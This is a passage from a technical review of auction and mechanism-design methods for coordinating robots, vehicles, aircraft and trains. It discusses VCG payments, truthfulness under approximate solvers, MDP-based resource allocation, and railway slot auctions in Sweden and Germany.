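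The game-map results are weaker evidence about crowded traffic than the number of agents suggests. Before each run, the software split the agents into groups that could plan independently, and with 30 agents these groups averaged only 1.8 members on one map and 2.5 on the other. All the agents also bid as the theory prescribes, so the tests measure computing time but not whether the method resists lying.

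### Ten bids per agent

Gautier, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiated Path Planning for Non-Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, reduce the work by letting each agent bid on only ten paths. The auctioneer solves winner determination for these bids as a mixed integer program. If no combination gives every agent a path, it moves on to a second stage:

1. It makes three joint plans of its own by prioritised planning, with the agents in a different order each time.
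2. It estimates what each new path is worth to its agent from the most similar path on which that agent bid.
3. It offers the plan with the highest estimated welfare to all the agents. If an agent refuses, the auctioneer lowers its estimate for that agent and sorts the plans again. A plan that an agent refuses even at an estimate of zero drops out.

The auction ends when every agent accepts the same plan or no plan is left.

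An agent's ten shortest paths often differ by only a cell or two, so one rival in the wrong place can block them all. Gautier and colleagues therefore also let agents choose paths that overlap as little as possible in space and time, which made the auction much more likely to find a joint plan at once.

The experiments compared the methods on two small game maps with 286 and 168 cells, with 100 trials for each setting and a limit of 300 seconds. iBundle had the lowest success rate, mainly because its agents bid on every path of equal length, and the first round alone could use up the time. In a model warehouse with long aisles, where few paths have the same length, iBundle did about as well as the new method. The costs per agent are hard to compare because each average covers only the cases that the method solved, and iBundle solved mostly easy ones.

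Gautier and colleagues acknowledge that their auction is not truthful, but argue that it is hard to manipulate. They regard the first stage as truthful because it uses VCG payments, but the limit of ten bids weakens this claim. No set of ten paths is always best for an agent to submit, since the best set depends on where it expects the others to go. The VCG proof does not apply to the second stage, because an agent can veto plans and the payments depend on estimated values.

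### Why an early stop can reward lying

If the planner stops the solver early and calculates VCG payments from the best plan so far, an agent may gain by lying.

Suppose the planner at the junction accepts the first plan that costs at most 3 more than the lower bound, and the solver first tries the plan in which agent 1 waits. With honest reports, that plan costs 3 and the solver stops. Agent 1 loses 3 and pays nothing, while agent 2 pays 3 to save 1. If agent 1 reports a waiting cost of 5, the same plan costs 5. The lower bound is at most 1, so the solver rejects this plan and goes on to find the one in which agent 2 waits. Agent 1 then goes first and pays 1, so lying cuts its total cost from 3 to 1.

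The proof fails here because the solver no longer minimises the total in the bracket, so a false report can lead to a lower total than a true one. In this case the lie helps everyone, since agent 2 is also better off waiting than paying 3. But agents that try to outguess a solver can make things worse. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives the example of an auction that mistakenly sells to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would then do better to bid just below Bob, and Bob would in turn want to bid below her. In some situations, Carol ends up with the item.

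Nisan and Ronen propose letting agents suggest other inputs for the solver to try, in addition to reporting their true costs. Agent 1 would report 3 and ask for a second run with 5. The planner compares the two plans at the reported costs and keeps the better one. An agent that knows of a useful lie can then have the solver try it without lying. Honesty is still not provably best in every case, because an agent might benefit from a lie that it cannot express as a suggestion.

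### Choosing from a fixed set of plans

The VCG proof still holds when the solver searches only some of the possible plans, as long as it finds the best plan in a set that the agents' reports cannot change. A method with this property is called maximal in range, and VCG payments calculated within the set make it truthful. Gautier and colleagues' statement that only optimal solvers can be truthful in such auctions is therefore too strong.

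Restricting the choice to a fixed set of plans can lead to poor results. Nisan and Ronen prove that if agents may value bundles in any way, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments must in effect be maximal in range, and that unless it is always optimal, it sometimes fails to give an item to the only agent that wants it. For a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, they show that such a mechanism is either always optimal or sometimes arbitrarily far from the optimum. These theorems do not cover agents that report only one or two numbers, but the same problem can arise at the junction. If the set contains only the plan in which agent 1 waits, agent 1 will wait however urgent its trip is.

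Friedrich and colleagues built three truthful mechanisms for path finding:

- Payment-CBS (PCBS) finds the best plan with CBS and charges the usual VCG payments.
- Exhaustive-PBS (EPBS) starts with each agent's shortest path. For each collision it makes two branches, one for each way of ranking the two agents, and replans. It continues until every branch is free of collisions, then takes the best of all the resulting plans. The ordinary version of this search stops at the first plan it finds, and the route it takes there depends on the reported costs.
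- Monte-Carlo prioritised planning (MCPP) draws, for example, 100 random rankings of all the agents before it looks at their costs. It runs prioritised planning once for each ranking and keeps the best plan.

Agents can wait off the map before they start, and they disappear at their goals, so every ranking gives a valid plan. If an agent stays at home because its path costs too much, EPBS and MCPP still keep the path reserved. Releasing it would make the other agents' paths, and therefore the set of plans, depend on what the agent reported.

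EPBS and MCPP also avoid the extra solves for payments. To calculate what agent *i* owes, they search the plans they have already found for the one that is best for the other agents, ignoring *i*'s cost and value but leaving its path in every plan. This preserves truthfulness, but an agent pays nothing for a delay that it causes in every plan in the set.

The experiments used four standard maps with 100 random cases per setting. The time limit was an hour on two maps and an hour and a half on the other two. The comparison was with first-come-first-served, here a single random ranking without payments, which resembles the European Union's rule for assigning airspace to drones. Friedrich and colleagues tested up to 3,000 agents on a 32 by 32 grid with a fifth of its cells blocked, up to 1,000 on one game map, and up to 1,500 on a larger game map and a city map of Paris. (The 3,000 agents outnumber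 the free cells on the grid, which is possible because agents wait off the map.)

PCBS gave the highest welfare but could not solve the larger cases in time, and EPBS scaled about as poorly. MCPP scaled much further and still achieved higher welfare than first-come-first-served, with a larger gain when it drew more rankings. Friedrich and colleagues note that the size of the gain depends on how they drew the agents' costs and values, and that more varied costs can make it arbitrarily large. Little improvement was possible on uncongested maps. When they stacked five copies of the Paris map to imitate airspace, even the optimal plan was barely better than first-come-first-served.

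Random rankings become less effective as conflicts multiply. Suppose 20 urgent agents each meet a different, less urgent one somewhere on the map. A random ranking puts the more urgent agent first in each pair half the time, so it gets all 20 pairs right about once in a million draws. A set of 100 random rankings has about a one in ten thousand chance of including one that does. The optimal plan would decide who goes first at each meeting separately.

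Nearly all the payments were zero or very small in a test of MCPP with 1,810 agents on the small grid. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that agents impose little cost on one another, but the payments may be small even if the agents delay one another a good deal. An agent pays nothing if the same ranking would have won without it, and one agent among 1,810 rarely decides which of 100 rankings wins.

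### A separate auction at every junction

A mechanism can let agents drive and hold an auction whenever two of them want the same place, rather than plan whole paths in advance. *SPARCAS* (Das, Nath and Saha, 2019) does this for robots on a network of tracks and roundabouts. At each time step, the robots in or about to enter a roundabout report how much moving now is worth to them. The mechanism picks the moves with the highest total value and charges VCG payments. It never fills the last place in a roundabout, because a full one can deadlock. Das and colleagues simulated up to 500 robots. Their method took much less planning time than an exact algorithm and needed no new joint plan when robots arrived or left.

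*SOCIALMAPF* (Chandra, Maligi and colleagues, 2022) uses similar auctions for robots that meet in doorways, corridors and narrow crossings. Agents look one time step ahead. If two want the same cell and neither can go elsewhere, they bid to move first, and the higher bidder pays for the delay it causes.

Friedrich and colleagues object that Chandra and colleagues prove truthfulness only for agents that consider nothing beyond the next move. Das and colleagues state the same assumption about their robots. The assumption matters because the value of a step depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a delay costs a robot 2, and its rival at the first junction bids 1. The robot can bid 2, go first and pay 1. But if an ambulance will hold it up for a step at the next junction anyway, it will have paid 1 for nothing. A robot that foresees this will bid 0, although its delay cost is still 2. Its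 best bid depends on later auctions, so an auction that is truthful for each single move need not be truthful for the whole trip.

### Fleets, false names and the money

A truthful mechanism protects against one agent lying on its own, but not against agents that lie together. Suppose a lorry's route crosses the routes of two vans at different places, and a delay costs the lorry 3 and each van 1. With honest reports, the lorry goes first and pays 2, and both vans wait. If one van falsely claims a delay cost of 4, both vans go first, but the liar pays 2 to avoid a delay that would cost it 1. If both vans claim 4, they go first and pay nothing, because the lorry would still have to wait for one van if the other were removed. The lorry bears a delay cost of 3, and the vans save 2 between them.

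The two vans could belong to one operator that registered them under different names. If the mechanism treated them as one bidder, the operator would pay 3 to save 2, and the lie would no longer be worthwhile. *Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that charges each fleet operator for all its aircraft together. It reserves places at vertiports, the landing sites for small electric aircraft that take off vertically. Operators bid on a menu of routes for each aircraft, and a mixed integer program picks at most one route per aircraft within the limits on arrivals, departures and parked aircraft. The joint charge prevents this kind of lie only if an operator cannot split itself into several companies.

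Aircraft already on the ground make the payments harder to calculate. An operator's parked aircraft take up space even if the operator makes no bids, so the planner cannot just delete the operator and solve again. Su and colleagues keep the operator's aircraft in the program and set its bids to zero.

They also subtract a cost for crowded vertiports and weight each operator's bids, so that regulators can favour newcomers. With fixed weights, operators still have an incentive to bid truthfully under VCG if the planner divides each operator's payment by that operator's weight. The weight must not depend on anything the operator can misreport. Su and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of fleet size as the weight to keep large operators from taking everything, but in their formula this gives larger fleets more weight and gives an operator with a single aircraft a weight of zero.

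Who receives the payments also affects whether agents report their true costs. If agent 1's payment at the junction went to agent 2, which has to wait, agent 2 could report a delay cost of 2.9, still go second and receive 2.9 instead of 1. The money must therefore go to someone whose report does not affect the amount. In the scheme by Das and colleagues, the payments from one roundabout go in equal shares to the robots elsewhere, so the system keeps no surplus. That works for robots with separate owners, but an operator that owns half the robots elsewhere gets back half of each payment it makes, which makes overbidding cheaper.

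Some designs avoid money. *Paying for Space* suggests that a payment could take the form of lower priority for future landings. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding*, Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues (2026) give robots non-tradable credits that record how cooperative each robot has been and influence who has to replan at the next conflict. In a simulated warehouse, this made service times more equal without lowering overall efficiency. Their robots are cooperative, though, so the test does not show whether credits would keep rival operators honest.

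### Fairness and aircraft corridors

A plan with the lowest social cost can leave some agents much worse off than others. Anand and colleagues criticise the mechanisms of Friedrich and colleagues for this and add fairness conditions. One condition, *ε*-envy-freeness, requires any two agents' welfare, meaning value minus travel cost, to differ by at most *ε*. The method picks the plan with the highest reported welfare among those that meet the conditions. For each step in its path, an agent pays the lowest cost it could have reported and still received that path.

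Anand and colleagues state without proof that this mechanism is truthful, but the junction is a counterexample. Suppose arrival is worth 20 to agent 1 and 14 to agent 2, each step costs them 3 and 1 respectively, and *ε* is 2.

| | Agent 1 first | Agent 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare at true costs | 14 and 11, unfair | 11 and 12, fair |
| Welfare if agent 1 reports 3.6 | 12.8 and 11, fair | 9.2 and 12, unfair |

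If agent 1 reports honestly, it goes second. Its threshold is 2, so it pays 6 for three steps and has 5 left. If it reports 3.6 instead, it looks poorer than it is, and a plan in which it goes first appears fair. Its threshold is then 3.5, so it pays 7 for two steps and has 7 left. The set of fair plans depends on the reports, so the mechanism is not maximal in range. Anand and colleagues measured how quickly their algorithms find fair plans, but their experiments did not include agents that lie.

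A planner can still pursue some kinds of fairness without giving agents a reason to misreport their costs. It can fix the operators' weights in advance, or allow only plans that meet a rule based on public facts, such as a maximum wait of ten steps for any agent.

In *Paying for Space*, the set of possible plans also depends on the reports. The method plans for aircraft that share a landing corridor, and each operator reports how much it minds being far from its goal and using its engines. The lines that divide the airspace between the aircraft are based on trajectories that a central program calculates from these reports, so a false report changes which plans are possible. The planner also solves the problem in stages and may miss the best plan. The paper therefore calls the method "incentive-aware rather than strategyproof".

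In 70 simulated landings with three aircraft, one randomly chosen aircraft multiplied its reported costs by 100. Without payments, lying benefited that aircraft on average. With VCG-style payments, honesty was better on average, by more than ten times the liar's average gain without payments. Lying still helped in some runs, however, and an operator that could recognise those situations beforehand would have a reason to lie in them, so a favourable average is much weaker than a guarantee. The lies raised the total true cost by only about 0.9% under the full method.

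Calculating the payments takes up most of the computing time. For *N* aircraft, the planner solves *N*² + 2*N* + 2 nonlinear programs, or 17 for three aircraft and 37 for five. The central computation took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five. In the three-aircraft example, the last landing was due after 22 seconds.

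## What changes when moves have uncertain outcomes?

In the models so far, a vehicle that sets out for the next cell always arrives one step later. But real robots slip, and gusts push drones off course, so an operator cannot commit to a fixed path. It needs a policy, a rule that gives the next action for every situation the vehicle may end up in. The value of a shared place or tool to the operator depends on the best policy the operator could follow with it.

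### Counting expected visits

The standard model of such a vehicle is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, such as the vehicle's position and the time, and a set of actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* brings a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which is negative for a cost, and leads to state *σ* with probability *p*(*σ* | *s*, *a*). This probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward one step later counts *γ* times as much, where the discount factor *γ* can be 1 if every trip is sure to end.

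A linear program finds the best policy. Its variables *x*(*s*, *a*) are the expected numbers of times the vehicle takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. If *α*(*σ*) is the probability of starting in state *σ*, the program maximises Σₛ Σₐ *r*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*), subject to *x* ≥ 0 and, for every state *σ*,

Σₐ *x*(*σ*, *a*) = *α*(*σ*) + *γ* Σₛ Σₐ *p*(*σ* | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*).

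The left side counts departures from the state, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. If every move succeeds and the state includes the time, this is the flow conservation rule of the time-expanded graph. Suppose each attempt by agent 1 at the junction to leave its start fails with probability 0.2, in which case the agent stays where it is. The expected number of attempts *x* satisfies *x* = 1 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 1.25.

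At a corner of this program's feasible region, the vehicle takes only one action in each state it visits. Some corner is always optimal, so a vehicle on its own never needs to choose at random.

### One program for resources and policies

With several vehicles, the obvious model is one large MDP whose states are the vehicles' joint positions, but its size grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2004), Dolgov and Durfee considered 15 agents with 100 states and nine actions each, for which the joint table of transition probabilities would have about 10⁷⁴ entries.

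They avoid this table by assuming that agents affect one another only through limited resources. Their example is a group of planetary rovers that share a store of tools. Each action needs certain tools, and once the rovers have left the store, each rover's results depend only on its own actions.

When moves have uncertain outcomes, an agent has to solve a planning problem to work out what a tool is worth. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) describes a delivery agent that needs a truck for any work and also a forklift to deliver appliances. If the truck starts in good condition and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's best policy is worth 50 without a forklift and 95.3 with one. A forklift without a truck is worth nothing. A mechanic adds nothing because, under the best policy, the truck is serviced every second year and never breaks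 down. If the truck is broken at the start, the mechanic is essential.

An agent could work out the value of every possible bundle of resources, but ten resources already make 1,024 bundles. Dolgov and Durfee instead put the agents' visit-count programs side by side and connect them with binary variables. Let *δᵢ*(*o*) be 1 if agent *i* holds resource *o*. The program maximises the agents' total expected reward, subject to:

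- Flow conservation for each agent, as above.
- For each agent and resource, the sum of *xᵢ*(*s*, *a*) over all states and all actions that need *o* is at most *X δᵢ*(*o*).
- For each resource, the *δᵢ*(*o*) of all agents add up to at most the number of units available.
- For each agent, the total weight (or cost) of the resources it holds is within its own limit.

The second constraint rules out every action that needs the resource when *δᵢ*(*o*) is 0. It has no effect when *δᵢ*(*o*) is 1, because the constant *X* is at least as large as any possible visit count. The solver therefore chooses the resources and the policies together.

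This is the big-M technique again, with the same weakness. In the delivery example, *X* is 40, and the best policy uses the forklift about 5.3 times in discounted terms. In the LP relaxation, 0.13 of a forklift is enough for that, so two such agents can easily share one. A separate constant of 10 for the forklift raises each agent's share to 0.53, which nearly rules out sharing.

With 15 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, the solver took less than 30 seconds on a 2004 desktop computer. In the later tests on smaller grids, problems with 25 agents and ten resource types took about 30 minutes on average. The program for a problem of that size has 250 binary variables, while one with a variable for each agent and bundle would have 25,600. More resource types did not always make the problem harder. Dolgov and Durfee solved a case with up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles in under a minute, because each action needed only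 two types and the agents rarely competed for the same one. Problems were also easy when resources were very scarce or plentiful, so most tests used a level in between.

The joint model, with its 10⁷⁴ entries, can represent agents that react to one another, but the smaller program cannot, so comparing their sizes needs some care. This limitation doesn't matter when agents interact only through resources allocated in advance.

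The problem is still NP-complete, even for one agent whose actions always succeed. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The agent passes through one state per item. In each state, it can either collect the item's value with an action that needs a tool of the same weight, or move on with nothing. Finding the best policy therefore solves the knapsack problem. The problem is hard because an action needs its tool no matter how rarely the agent takes it. By contrast, a limit on expected fuel use would be linear in the visit counts and need no binary variables.

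### Reserving a place the agent may not reach

Allocating resources once works better for tools than for road space, because an agent that held the centre of the junction permanently would block the other from crossing. *Combinatorial Resource Scheduling for Multiagent MDPs* (Dolgov, James and Samples, 2007) instead allocates resources over time to agents that arrive and leave. Its binary variables indicate whether each agent holds each resource at each time step, and whether the agent is active then. In one version an agent keeps the same resources throughout its active period, and in the other they can be reassigned at every step.

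Both versions were tested on a simulated repair shop with up to ten mechanics. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of mechanics, but not with the time horizon or the number of resource types. The flexible version was often much faster to solve, and its optimal value is never lower than the other version's. Both versions require all arrival and departure times in advance.

The flexible version can treat the right to enter the junction's centre at each step as a resource. Suppose agent 1 slips as before, all other moves succeed, and each step of delay again costs agent 1 three units and agent 2 one. The table gives the expected delay costs.

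| Who may enter the centre | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 at time 1, agent 1 from time 2 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Agent 1 at time 1, agent 2 at time 2, agent 1 from time 3 | 1.35 | 1 | 2.35 |
| Agent 1 at times 1 and 2, agent 2 at time 3, agent 1 from time 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 2.87 |
| Agent 1 until it gets through, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The program would choose the second row, the best schedule that the planner can fix in advance. The last row is better, but it requires knowing, before agent 2 moves, whether agent 1 has slipped. That needs a policy for the joint state, which the smaller program avoids.

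Dropping the whole-number requirement can cause collisions, because the limit on robots in each cell then holds only on average. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Competition Using Mixed Integer and Linear Programs* (Bererton, 2004) describes two robots that must swap ends of a three-cell corridor with an alcove in the middle. In the only kind of plan that works, one robot waits in the alcove, at a total cost of 7. The linear program finds a plan with a cost of 5, in which each robot goes straight ahead with probability one half and otherwise waits a step first. Every cell then holds at most one robot on average, but the robots can still drive into each other.

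At the slippery junction, the linear program sends agent 2 into the centre at time 1 with probability 0.2 and at time 2 otherwise. The expected delay cost falls to 1.55, but the vehicles would meet in the centre about 29% of the time.

Bererton's remedy requires every visit count to be 0 or 1, which guarantees collision-free paths if moves always succeed. It fails if agent 1 can slip, because the agent's chance of being in the centre after one attempt is 0.8 whatever the planner does. The binary variables must then represent the right to enter, as in the programs above.

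### A decision process as a bid

Dolgov and Durfee also use their program to determine the winners of an auction. Each operator submits its MDP as its bid, including the resources its actions need. The auctioneer solves the program and charges each operator a VCG payment equal to the value the others lose because it takes part. An operator could lie about its rewards or about how often its robot slips, but the payments remove the incentive to do either, because both lies affect only the reported value of each allocation.

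The guarantee that honest operators lose nothing by taking part holds only on average. An operator that buys the centre at time 1 pays for it even if its robot slips.

Operators may not want to reveal their decision processes to an auctioneer. Dolgov and Durfee show that an operator can rescale its visit counts and recombine its flow equations before it submits them. If *X* is large enough for the rescaled counts, the program's value stays the same, and so do the resources it needs, which depend only on which counts are positive. The auctioneer can no longer work out the probabilities and rewards, though it still sees which resources each action needs.

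All of this assumes that operators report once, before anyone moves, and that resources don't change hands unexpectedly afterwards.

### When private information changes on the way

A single report from each operator is not enough if operators learn things during the trip that the planner needs to know. Suppose agent 2's cargo has a one in ten chance of becoming urgent before the junction, which raises its delay cost from 1 to 5, and only its operator can tell. The best policy is to let agent 1 go first unless the cargo is urgent. If the operators settle all payments before departure, agent 2 can claim its cargo is urgent even when it is not, which lowers its own delay cost by one and raises agent 1's by three.

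Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, solve this with payments in every period. The planner first computes the best joint policy. In each period it then does the following:

1. It asks each agent for its current state.
2. It carries out the joint action that the policy prescribes for the reported states.
3. It pays each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards in that period, minus a fixed amount.

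The first part of the payment makes each agent's income equal to the whole group's reward, apart from a fixed amount, so each agent wants the planner to choose the best joint action. The fixed amount for agent *i* is (1 − *γ*)*V₋ᵢ*, where *V₋ᵢ* is the others' expected total reward under the policy, calculated from the initial state. The planner knows that state, so no report can change the amount. On average the two parts cancel, so the planner neither gains nor loses money.

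At the junction, we can express the payments as delay costs. Agent 2 pays whatever delay it causes agent 1, minus the average of 0.3.

| Agent 2's cargo | Report | Delay cost | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | Not urgent | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Not urgent | Urgent | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Urgent | Urgent | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Urgent | Not urgent | 5 | −0.3 | 4.7 |

Honesty is best in both cases, and an honest agent 2 pays nothing on average.

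Cavallo and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each agent's report depends only on its current state, and no agent can gain by lying, whatever has happened before, as long as the others report truthfully from then on. This is weaker than strategyproofness, under which honesty is best whatever the others report. The planner's policy assumes that the other agents' states change as their models predict. If their future reports follow a different pattern, the policy may not be the best one, and an agent might gain by lying.

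The result requires that the planner know every agent's MDP, that the agents know it does, and that all of them discount the future at the same rate. The planner must also be able to enforce the actions and collect the payments.

An agent that expects to gain on average when it joins may later want to leave. In an example from Cavallo and colleagues, agent 1 has an even chance of earning either 1 in every later period or nothing. Agent 2 earns 0.4 per period, receives agent 1's reward as a payment and pays a fixed 0.5. If agent 1 earns nothing, agent 2 loses 0.1 in every later period. The planner can offer new terms whenever it can observe all the states directly, for example if the vehicles return to a depot every night.

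The mechanism also makes the planner work over the joint state space again, because it needs the best joint policy. Cavallo and colleagues avoid this only in a special case where one agent can act in each period and the states of the others don't change, as when jobs compete for one server. The planner can then calculate an index for each agent separately and always choose the agent with the highest index.

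### Charging for expected traffic

*Congestion-aware path coordination game with Markov decision process dynamics* (Li, Calderone and Açıkmeşe, 2022) keeps the agents' MDPs separate and uses no integer variables. Each agent chooses its probabilities of being in each place at each time. The cost of a place rises with the expected traffic there, which is the sum of the agents' probabilities, each multiplied by an impact factor *αᵢ*. A lorry might have a factor of 2 and a car a factor of 1. The factor also multiplies the agent's own congestion cost, so the model cannot represent a light drone that causes little congestion but is strongly affected by it.

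This is a potential game, in which one function tracks every agent's incentives. Here the potential is convex if congestion costs never fall as traffic rises and each agent has a small extra cost that rises with its own probability of taking an action. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, at the minimum of the potential. The algorithm finds it by repeating three steps:

1. It calculates the cost of every place and time from the current expected traffic.
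2. Each agent finds its best policy for these costs on its own.
3. Each agent shifts its probabilities part of the way towards that policy, by a smaller fraction in each round.

The work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Li and colleagues call the result a Nash equilibrium, but their agents take the current costs as given and ignore their own effect on them. Suppose a lone agent chooses between two routes. The first has a cost equal to the probability that the agent uses it, and the second always has a cost of 0.6. In their equilibrium, the agent uses the first route with probability 0.6, and its average cost is 0.6. Using the first route with probability 0.3 would lower the average cost to 0.51.

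The method also no longer guarantees that robots avoid collisions. Li and colleagues simulated three robots carrying packages across a grid of five rows and ten columns, where moves could fail and packages arrived at random. The probabilities settled after about 20 rounds, and average delivery times were close to the shortest possible without other robots. But the robots still collided, and the one with the lowest impact factor, which gave congestion the least weight, collided most often. Raising the cost of congestion makes collisions rarer, but two robots that choose independently will sometimes meet if each has some chance of being in the same cell at the same time.

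## What has been learned from rail and air traffic, where operators really compete?

Rail and air authorities face the junction problem every day when they decide which company's train or plane goes first. Researchers have designed integer programs and auctions for both, but railways have mostly kept to negotiation and priority rules. Airlines exchange landing slots under rules that involve no money.

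### An auction for whole trains

In the early 1990s the Swedish parliament ordered its rail administration to keep the tracks but sell access to private firms. Consultants at Coopers & Lybrand argued that a simple auction could not work because whether one train can run depends on all the others in the timetable, which leaves no independent units of capacity to sell. Brewer and Plott (1995) designed an auction to test this claim in *A Binary Conflict Ascending Price (BICAP) Mechanism for the Decentralized Allocation*.

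Bidders compete for whole trains, each with a fixed path and timing. Every conflict includes at least one pair of trains that cannot both run, so a list of forbidden pairs covers all conflicts. Let *x_f* be 1 if train *f* runs and 0 otherwise, and let *b_f* be the highest bid for it. After every bid, a computer finds the set of trains that maximises Σ *b_f x_f*, subject to *x_f* + *x_g* ≤ 1 for each forbidden pair. The auction ends when nobody has bid for a set length of time, and the winners pay their bids.

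The test used nine possible trains on a single track from Stockholm through Uppsala to Borlänge, with a sidetrack at Uppsala. One slow train, G, conflicts with six others. In one example, G is worth 1,604 to one operator, while three faster trains, each wanted by a different operator, are worth 3,022 in total. Each of these three operators gains if the other two bid enough to displace G, so each is tempted to bid low and let the others pay.

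Ten students at the California Institute of Technology bid in each of three sessions, which had 21 trials in total. The auction found the best schedule in 18 trials and reached 82%, 65% and 93% of the best value in the other three. About a third of the bids were for trains outside the current winning set and did not change it. These bids cost nothing when made, but they made it easier for a later bid to displace the winners. This is how the operators of the faster trains could overcome G.

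The result refutes the claim that such an auction is impossible in principle, and Brewer and Plott claim no more than that. Because they chose values that always kept G out of the best schedule, the test does not show what happens when one large bid should beat several small ones. When a student mistyped a bid and stood to lose $10 to $50, the experimenter restarted the round, which a real auctioneer could hardly do.

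### When each dispatcher sells its own stretch

A fixed list of trains leaves operators little room to adjust their timing. *An Auction-Based Method for Decentralized Train Scheduling* (Parkes and Ungar, 2001) instead lets each train's agent build its own schedule. A separate dispatcher controls each territory and sells the right to enter and leave it at particular times. An agent might bid for its train to enter after 10:00 and leave by 13:30. The dispatcher solves a mixed integer program to find the bids that bring in the most money while letting trains meet and pass safely. It then raises the prices of the losing bids, much as iBundle does.

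Parkes and Ungar simulated this on lines with two to four territories and compared it with one central program that was given every train's value and costs. The table shows averages over ten cases for four of the nine settings.

| Territories | Trains | Value, central program | Value, auction | Auction revenue | Time, central program | Time, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | $895 | $850 | $315 | 97 s | 15 s |
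| 2 | 15 | $2,097 | $1,737 | $1,045 | 2,022 s | 2,568 s |
| 4 | 5 | $898 | $768 | $700 | 886 s | 27 s |
| 4 | 15 | $1,132 | $2,162 | $2,142 | 3,155 s | 2,448 s |

In the largest setting, the auction did much better than the central solver, but only because the solver had to stop after an hour. If it had finished, it would have found a plan at least as good. Fifteen trains worth about $200 each could produce at most about $3,000, so the auction may also have been well short of the best plan.

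The last row shows a worse problem for operators, who paid $2,142 for schedules worth $2,162, leaving a total of $20 for 15 trains. Parkes and Ungar suspect that some trains bought times in one territory that they could not use because they failed to get matching times in the next. This risk would make a real operator bid cautiously, but the simulated trains bid for the best schedule at current prices.

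### A German network with 946 requests

When Borndörfer, Grötschel and colleagues published *An Auctioning Approach to Railway Slot Allocation* in 2005, German rules provided for bidding only when requests of equal priority clashed. Critics pointed out that the winner of one bottleneck might block other scarce stretches and push out trains whose operators had taken no part in the bidding. The paper's auction removes this risk by selling whole routes and allocating all requests at once.

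In this design, an operator can state in its bid how much each change to a train's timing would cost it. In one example, an operator offers €13,000 for a high-speed train that leaves between 7:45 and 8:15 and takes three hours. Each minute outside the departure window lowers the bid by €100, each extra minute of travel lowers it by €200, and a stop in a third city adds €1,000. If the planner schedules the train to leave at 8:20, take three hours and ten minutes, and make the optional stop, the operator pays 13,000 − 500 − 2,000 + 1,000 = €11,500.

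The program routes each accepted train through a time-expanded network with one-minute steps and maximises the total of the adjusted bids. Its safety constraints set a minimum interval between trains that depends on their types and order. Trains of the same type can usually follow one another more closely, so grouping them increases capacity. A variable *zᵢ* is 1 if the auctioneer accepts bid *i*. The constraint *z*₁ = *z*₂ links bids for an outward and a return trip that are useful only together, and *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ 1 prevents the auctioneer from accepting both of two alternatives.

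The rules forbid an operator from making its bid conditional on a competitor staying off the line. An operator can ask for a connection to a city but not to a particular company's train, because a dominant firm could otherwise tie all its bids together and win them as a block.

Borndörfer and colleagues tested the program on the lines around Hannover, Kassel and Fulda, with 31 stations and 45 line segments. The 2002 timetable had 310 trains there between 9:00 and 15:00. They added copies of each train scheduled 15 and 30 minutes later, plus a few other trains, for a total of 946 requests with random values.

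| Departure may shift by up to | Trains scheduled | Total value (no shift = 100) | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 420 | 100 | 6 seconds |
| 1 minute | 496 | 116 | 8 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 617 | 129 | 1 day |
| 5 minutes | 737 | 131 | 3 days |

One minute of flexibility brought more than half of the total gain and added two seconds of computing time. The fifth minute added 120 trains but only about 1% to the value. The increase over 310 trains overstates the spare capacity, because the requests had no intermediate stops and no penalty for late arrival. The model also reduces each station to a limit on the number of trains, and Borndörfer and colleagues had not yet shown that such a timetable would work with real tracks and signals.

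In a second test, simulated operators raised their losing bids by 20% per round up to their limit. When 15 extra freight trains joined the bidding, the number of freight trains in the final schedule rose from 28 to 42. The auctions with extra requests took 9 to 47 rounds. Each round needs a new solution, so a program that takes three days to solve is too slow for these auctions.

Solvers have improved since. *Railway Track Allocation by Rapid Branching* (Borndörfer, Schlechte and Weider, 2010) presents a method that finds high-quality whole-number solutions for large networks. A Swedish pilot from 2017 to 2020 used this method. According to *Time-tabling for the future*, a page by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the pilot, the timetable included every requested train, but the model could not prove that it was close to optimal. That would be good enough for a railway that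 only wants a timetable, but in an auction, VCG payments based on such a solution would no longer guarantee honest bids.

### Why railways still negotiate

No railway has adopted any of these three auctions. Britain considered auctioning train paths during its rail reform but did not do so. Sweden, whose reform prompted the first experiment, uses negotiation backed by priority rules. Broman, Eliasson and Aronsson explain why in *A Mixed Method for Railway Capacity Allocation*, drawing partly on interviews with operators and officials.

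Operators first try to resolve timetable conflicts themselves. One often moves a train by a few minutes, partly to earn goodwill for the next time it needs a favour. If they can't agree, the infrastructure agency decides by fixed criteria, which happens only a few times a year. This process works between a commuter line and a freight company. It works badly between two companies that run express trains on the same line, because neither wants to help its rival and the criteria rank their trains equally. A newcomer also struggles to find out how to get a good departure time.

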